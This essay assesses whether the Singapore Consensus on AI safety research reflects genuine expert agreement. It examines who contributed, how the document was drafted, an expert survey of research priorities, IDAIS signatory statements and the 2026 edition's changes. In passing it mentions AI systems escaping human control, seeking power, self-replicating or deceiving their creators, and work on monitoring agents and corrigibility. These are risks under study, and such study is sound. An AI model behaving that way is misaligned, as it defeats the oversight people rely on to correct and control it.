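Supporters of the Singapore Consensus treated its guest list as evidence of agreement from the day of its release. In Davies's *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, the Euronews article from that day, Tegmark said that the Paris AI summit in February "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The United States and Britain had refused to sign the summit's declaration. Singapore's government, he said, "was clever to say yes, there is an agreement". Xue was a little more careful, calling the document "a promising sign that the global community is coming together". (A pull quote in the article also credits Xue with a remark about rival governments and "nuclear blow-ups", but the main text gives it to Tegmark.)

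Neither man spelled out the argument, but it seems to rest on three premises: the list includes people who usually disagree, being listed means they accept the text, and the text contains claims that somebody could reject. If all three are true, the agreement is real and rather surprising. The list could look just as impressive without much agreement if any of them is false.

### Rivals and sceptics

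The list includes rivals, with fifteen contributors from Chinese institutions and staff from six large AI developers. But people who compete for customers or for national advantage don't necessarily disagree about safety research. As Tegmark told Davies, companies can share their safety concerns without sharing "their secret sauce". The 2025 document gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information. Agreement among rivals is less surprising if they give up so little by cooperating.

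Tegmark could reply that the Paris summit showed how easily agreement fails even when interests overlap. But the disagreement in Paris was between governments, and the Singapore list isn't evidence that they had resolved it. Davies wrote that "leaders from 11 countries" attended, but most of the people named were researchers, all took part in an individual capacity, and none worked for the American federal government. Davies also reported that the countries that didn't join the Paris declaration objected to its lack of substance, not to AI safety. That explanation fits Britain better than the United States, whose vice president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against heavy regulation.

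Differences of opinion are a better test of agreement than rivalry, and the list covers a fairly wide range of views. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like current methods. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence is better known for work on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. The 2025 document addresses both concerns. It covers corrigibility, which means ensuring that a powerful system lets people correct it or shut it down, and cites an early paper on the subject from Bourgon's institute. It also recommends field tests of AI's present effects on inequality, privacy and mental health. Of the two, only Chowdhury returned for the 2026 edition.

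The range of names doesn't show that these experts agree about the danger. In its section on loss of control, the Singapore Consensus acknowledges "a lack of expert consensus" on how likely AI systems are to escape human control permanently. It quotes the International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts consider this implausible within the next several years and others consider it likely. The Singapore Consensus sensibly recommends research on better ways to estimate the risk, but experts can support that research precisely because they disagree about how likely the outcome is.

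The guests were also a selected group. At least 16 of the 113 contributors had already signed one or more joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. People who reject that focus on extreme risks were harder to find. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, for example, both regard much of the talk about superhuman AI as hype. The 2025 document cites two papers they helped to write on flaws in AI benchmarks and datasets, but neither researcher is listed as a contributor.

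A conference on safety research can reasonably invite safety researchers, just as a conference on heart disease invites cardiologists. But the guest list supports a narrower conclusion than Tegmark's claim about "people", because it is evidence mostly about those who already took the subject seriously.

Nobody from an institution in India, Africa or any Southeast Asian country except Singapore took part in 2025 either. The organisers did have contacts in the region. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singapore had run an exercise to test AI models with experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. Teo acknowledged the general problem in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), asking the AI community to broaden participation and saying that smaller countries should not be "merely" passive consumers of other people's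 technology.

### What the process recorded

The 2025 Singapore Consensus was meant to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". Its drafters held no vote, and their account of the process mentions no minimum level of support for each item and no record of dissent. It also doesn't explain what they did when two comments conflicted.

The same document recommends a more formal method, the Delphi method, for assessing AI risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. The organisers often decide beforehand what share of the experts must agree for there to be a consensus. Nothing in the published account suggests that anybody did this for the research priorities.

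The drafters also tried to be "inclusive of both terminology and research topic suggestions", which makes it easier for people to support the document without agreeing with each other. Suppose one participant asks for a section on mathematical proofs of safety and another asks for one on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If the drafters add both, each participant has a reason to be happy with the document, even if each considers the other's work a waste of money. A list made this way may contain every topic that at least one participant found worthwhile, rather than only the topics they all did.

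Still, a participant's decision not to object is some evidence of agreement. Participants received the draft and could object to it, and a researcher who thought the text was badly wrong would probably not have wanted to appear in it. The evidence is somewhat better for the 86 arXiv authors, because the archive's rules require consent. So strong opposition was probably rare among the people named. But the lists don't show who was enthusiastic and who merely had no serious objection, or who read all 40 pages rather than just the section on their own field.

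### What a contributor could have refused

The Singapore Consensus leaves out two subjects on which agreement would have been especially hard. It excludes AI policy, so nobody had to take a position on whether governments should license powerful models. It also makes "no claims whatsoever" that its definitions are better than others, so contributors didn't need to agree on what "alignment" means.

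The 2025 Singapore Consensus still makes substantive proposals, including some for systems that are less powerful by design. It distinguishes autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (performing a task well). A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow field. Both are easy to control. A system with all three properties would be the hardest to control, so the Singapore Consensus proposes research on building systems that lack at least one of them. Its diagram of the idea comes from *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who argues against building systems with all three.

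A person who endorses this research topic accepts that such limits might reduce risk and that somebody should find out how to impose them. They need not accept Aguirre's conclusion, support a law requiring limits, or want this research funded ahead of anything else on the list. An OpenAI researcher who is building a general system can support work on narrow systems as a useful extra, while Bourgon can support the same work as an alternative to building general systems. They would disagree about what to do with the results.

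Still, endorsement implies some substantive agreement. The section rests on the claim that risks generally rise with autonomy, generality and intelligence. Someone who thinks most of the harm comes from simple software, such as a faulty program for detecting welfare fraud, could reasonably reject that claim.

The best example for Tegmark's side is probably a short passage on tracking computer hardware, which recommends "gathering intelligence to monitor the distribution of AI hardware, both legal and illegal". American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so research on illegal distribution would largely be about chips that reach China. Contributors from Chinese institutions had an obvious reason to object, yet 14 of the 15 are listed as authors on arXiv. If they noticed the passage and accepted it, their agreement is real and rather surprising.

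In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept the topic but dropped the words about gathering intelligence. In the section on limits, the 2025 text called for ways to train systems that lack autonomy, while the 2026 text concentrates on "sandboxing", which restricts what an autonomous system can reach. The item on limiting intelligence became advice to match a system's intelligence to the task, partly to save resources. A company that sells AI agents would find both new versions easier to accept. The changes may only reflect how quickly agents had spread, but they are also consistent with the drafters softening whatever drew complaints to keep their support broad.

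### Asking experts to rate the research

A survey can measure agreement directly. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) published one, *Expert Survey*, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in the same month as the Singapore Consensus. They point out that the Consensus and similar overviews describe the field without trying to rank the research.

Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to take part in their survey, many of whom had written important papers on its topics. Only 53 took part, or about one in ten. Roughly half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for nonprofits. The survey covered 105 topics in 20 broad fields, and each participant chose some of the fields and rated the topics in them from 1 to 5. To rate importance, participants said how far they agreed that solving a topic's main problems would significantly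 reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. To rate tractability, they said whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien's team multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25.

| Topic | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
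| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Better methods and measures for testing | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |

The respondents agreed most closely about testing, monitoring and detection. They disagreed most about how to put safety mechanisms in place, and three topics in hardware and infrastructure security were among the ten with the widest spread of ratings. The 2025 document does not show this disagreement. It describes hardware that could block unauthorised computing jobs as held back mainly by engineering problems. Respondents also considered some topics, such as controlling access to a model's weights, important but hard to advance with $10 million, a distinction that a plain list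 of priorities cannot show.

The survey is itself weak evidence. The top topic's perfect score for importance comes from only three people, and 29 topics had too few ratings to count. People rated the fields they had chosen, which may have pushed the scores up, since researchers seldom consider their own subject unpromising. Two of the top 15 topics averaged below 4 on tractability, although O'Brien and colleagues say that all 15 averaged at least 4 on both questions. Readers can spot these problems because the survey's numbers are available, but they can't tell how many people supported each item in the Singapore Consensus.

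### Statements that people signed

IDAIS held four meetings from 2023 to 2025, and each produced a statement with a list of signatories. Six of the eight members of the Singapore planning committee signed at least one of these statements.

| Committee member | Oxford, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
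| Xue | – | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Zhang | Signed | Signed | – | Signed |
| Tegmark | Signed | – | – | Signed |
| Song | Signed | Signed | – | – |
| Ong | – | – | – | – |
| Maharaj | – | – | – | – |

These texts propose much more than research, and plenty of people who support safety research would refuse to sign them. The Oxford statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces, gives governments a responsibility to "rein in reckless competition". The signatories in Beijing called for a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power or deceive its creators. The Venice statement would make developers prove to their national authorities that their systems won't cross such lines. The version in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also suggests that countries could shut developers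 out of their markets for breaking global standards.

Some people who attended IDAIS meetings are not listed as signatories. IDAIS names Zhang among the scientists who met in Venice and Zhou Bowen, who later joined the 2026 steering committee, among those who met in Shanghai, but neither is on the list of signatories for the meeting they attended. They may have had reasons for not signing that were unrelated to the content, and Ong and Maharaj may never have been invited. Readers can still distinguish attendance from support at the IDAIS meetings, which is impossible with the Singapore list.

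The four IDAIS lists have a narrower range of names. Nobody on them is identified with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta, all of which had staff among the Singapore contributors. Anthropic does appear, through Sam Bowman, and so do several Chinese AI companies. The IDAIS organisers seem to have attracted fewer kinds of people because they asked much more of signatories than the Singapore drafters asked of contributors. A fifth IDAIS meeting, held in London in 2026, also ended in a signed declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

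The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Bengio and Russell both signed it. The 2025 Singapore document lists research on controlling superintelligence, which both supporters and opponents of the ban could endorse. How people establish a consensus matters for the ban too, because if a list of conference guests were enough, a company could meet the first condition by holding a well-attended conference.

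### The claim of agreement in 2026

The 2026 edition claims agreement more openly. In the summary, Bengio and colleagues say they are encouraged by "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities" across companies, countries and institutions, but they give no figures for it. They also set out the research that "experts judge most urgent" in each of seven policy areas, such as cyberattacks and child safety, without explaining how the experts decided this.

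Bengio and colleagues are more modest in the conclusion, where they mention "some points of disagreement" without naming them and concede that "not all contributors agree" on how to prioritise the research. They add that the contributors come from only some parts of the world. The two passages are compatible if the contributors agree that everything on the list is important but disagree about the order, though order matters a great deal in a document about priorities.

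It also affects which research gets funded. In her speech at the 2026 meeting, Teo welcomed offers to fund research projects "prioritised through the Consensus". A funder who can afford three projects gets little help from knowing that more than a hundred people found dozens of topics worthwhile. The organisers could easily find out more by asking each participant to rate every item and publishing the results, including how much the ratings differed.
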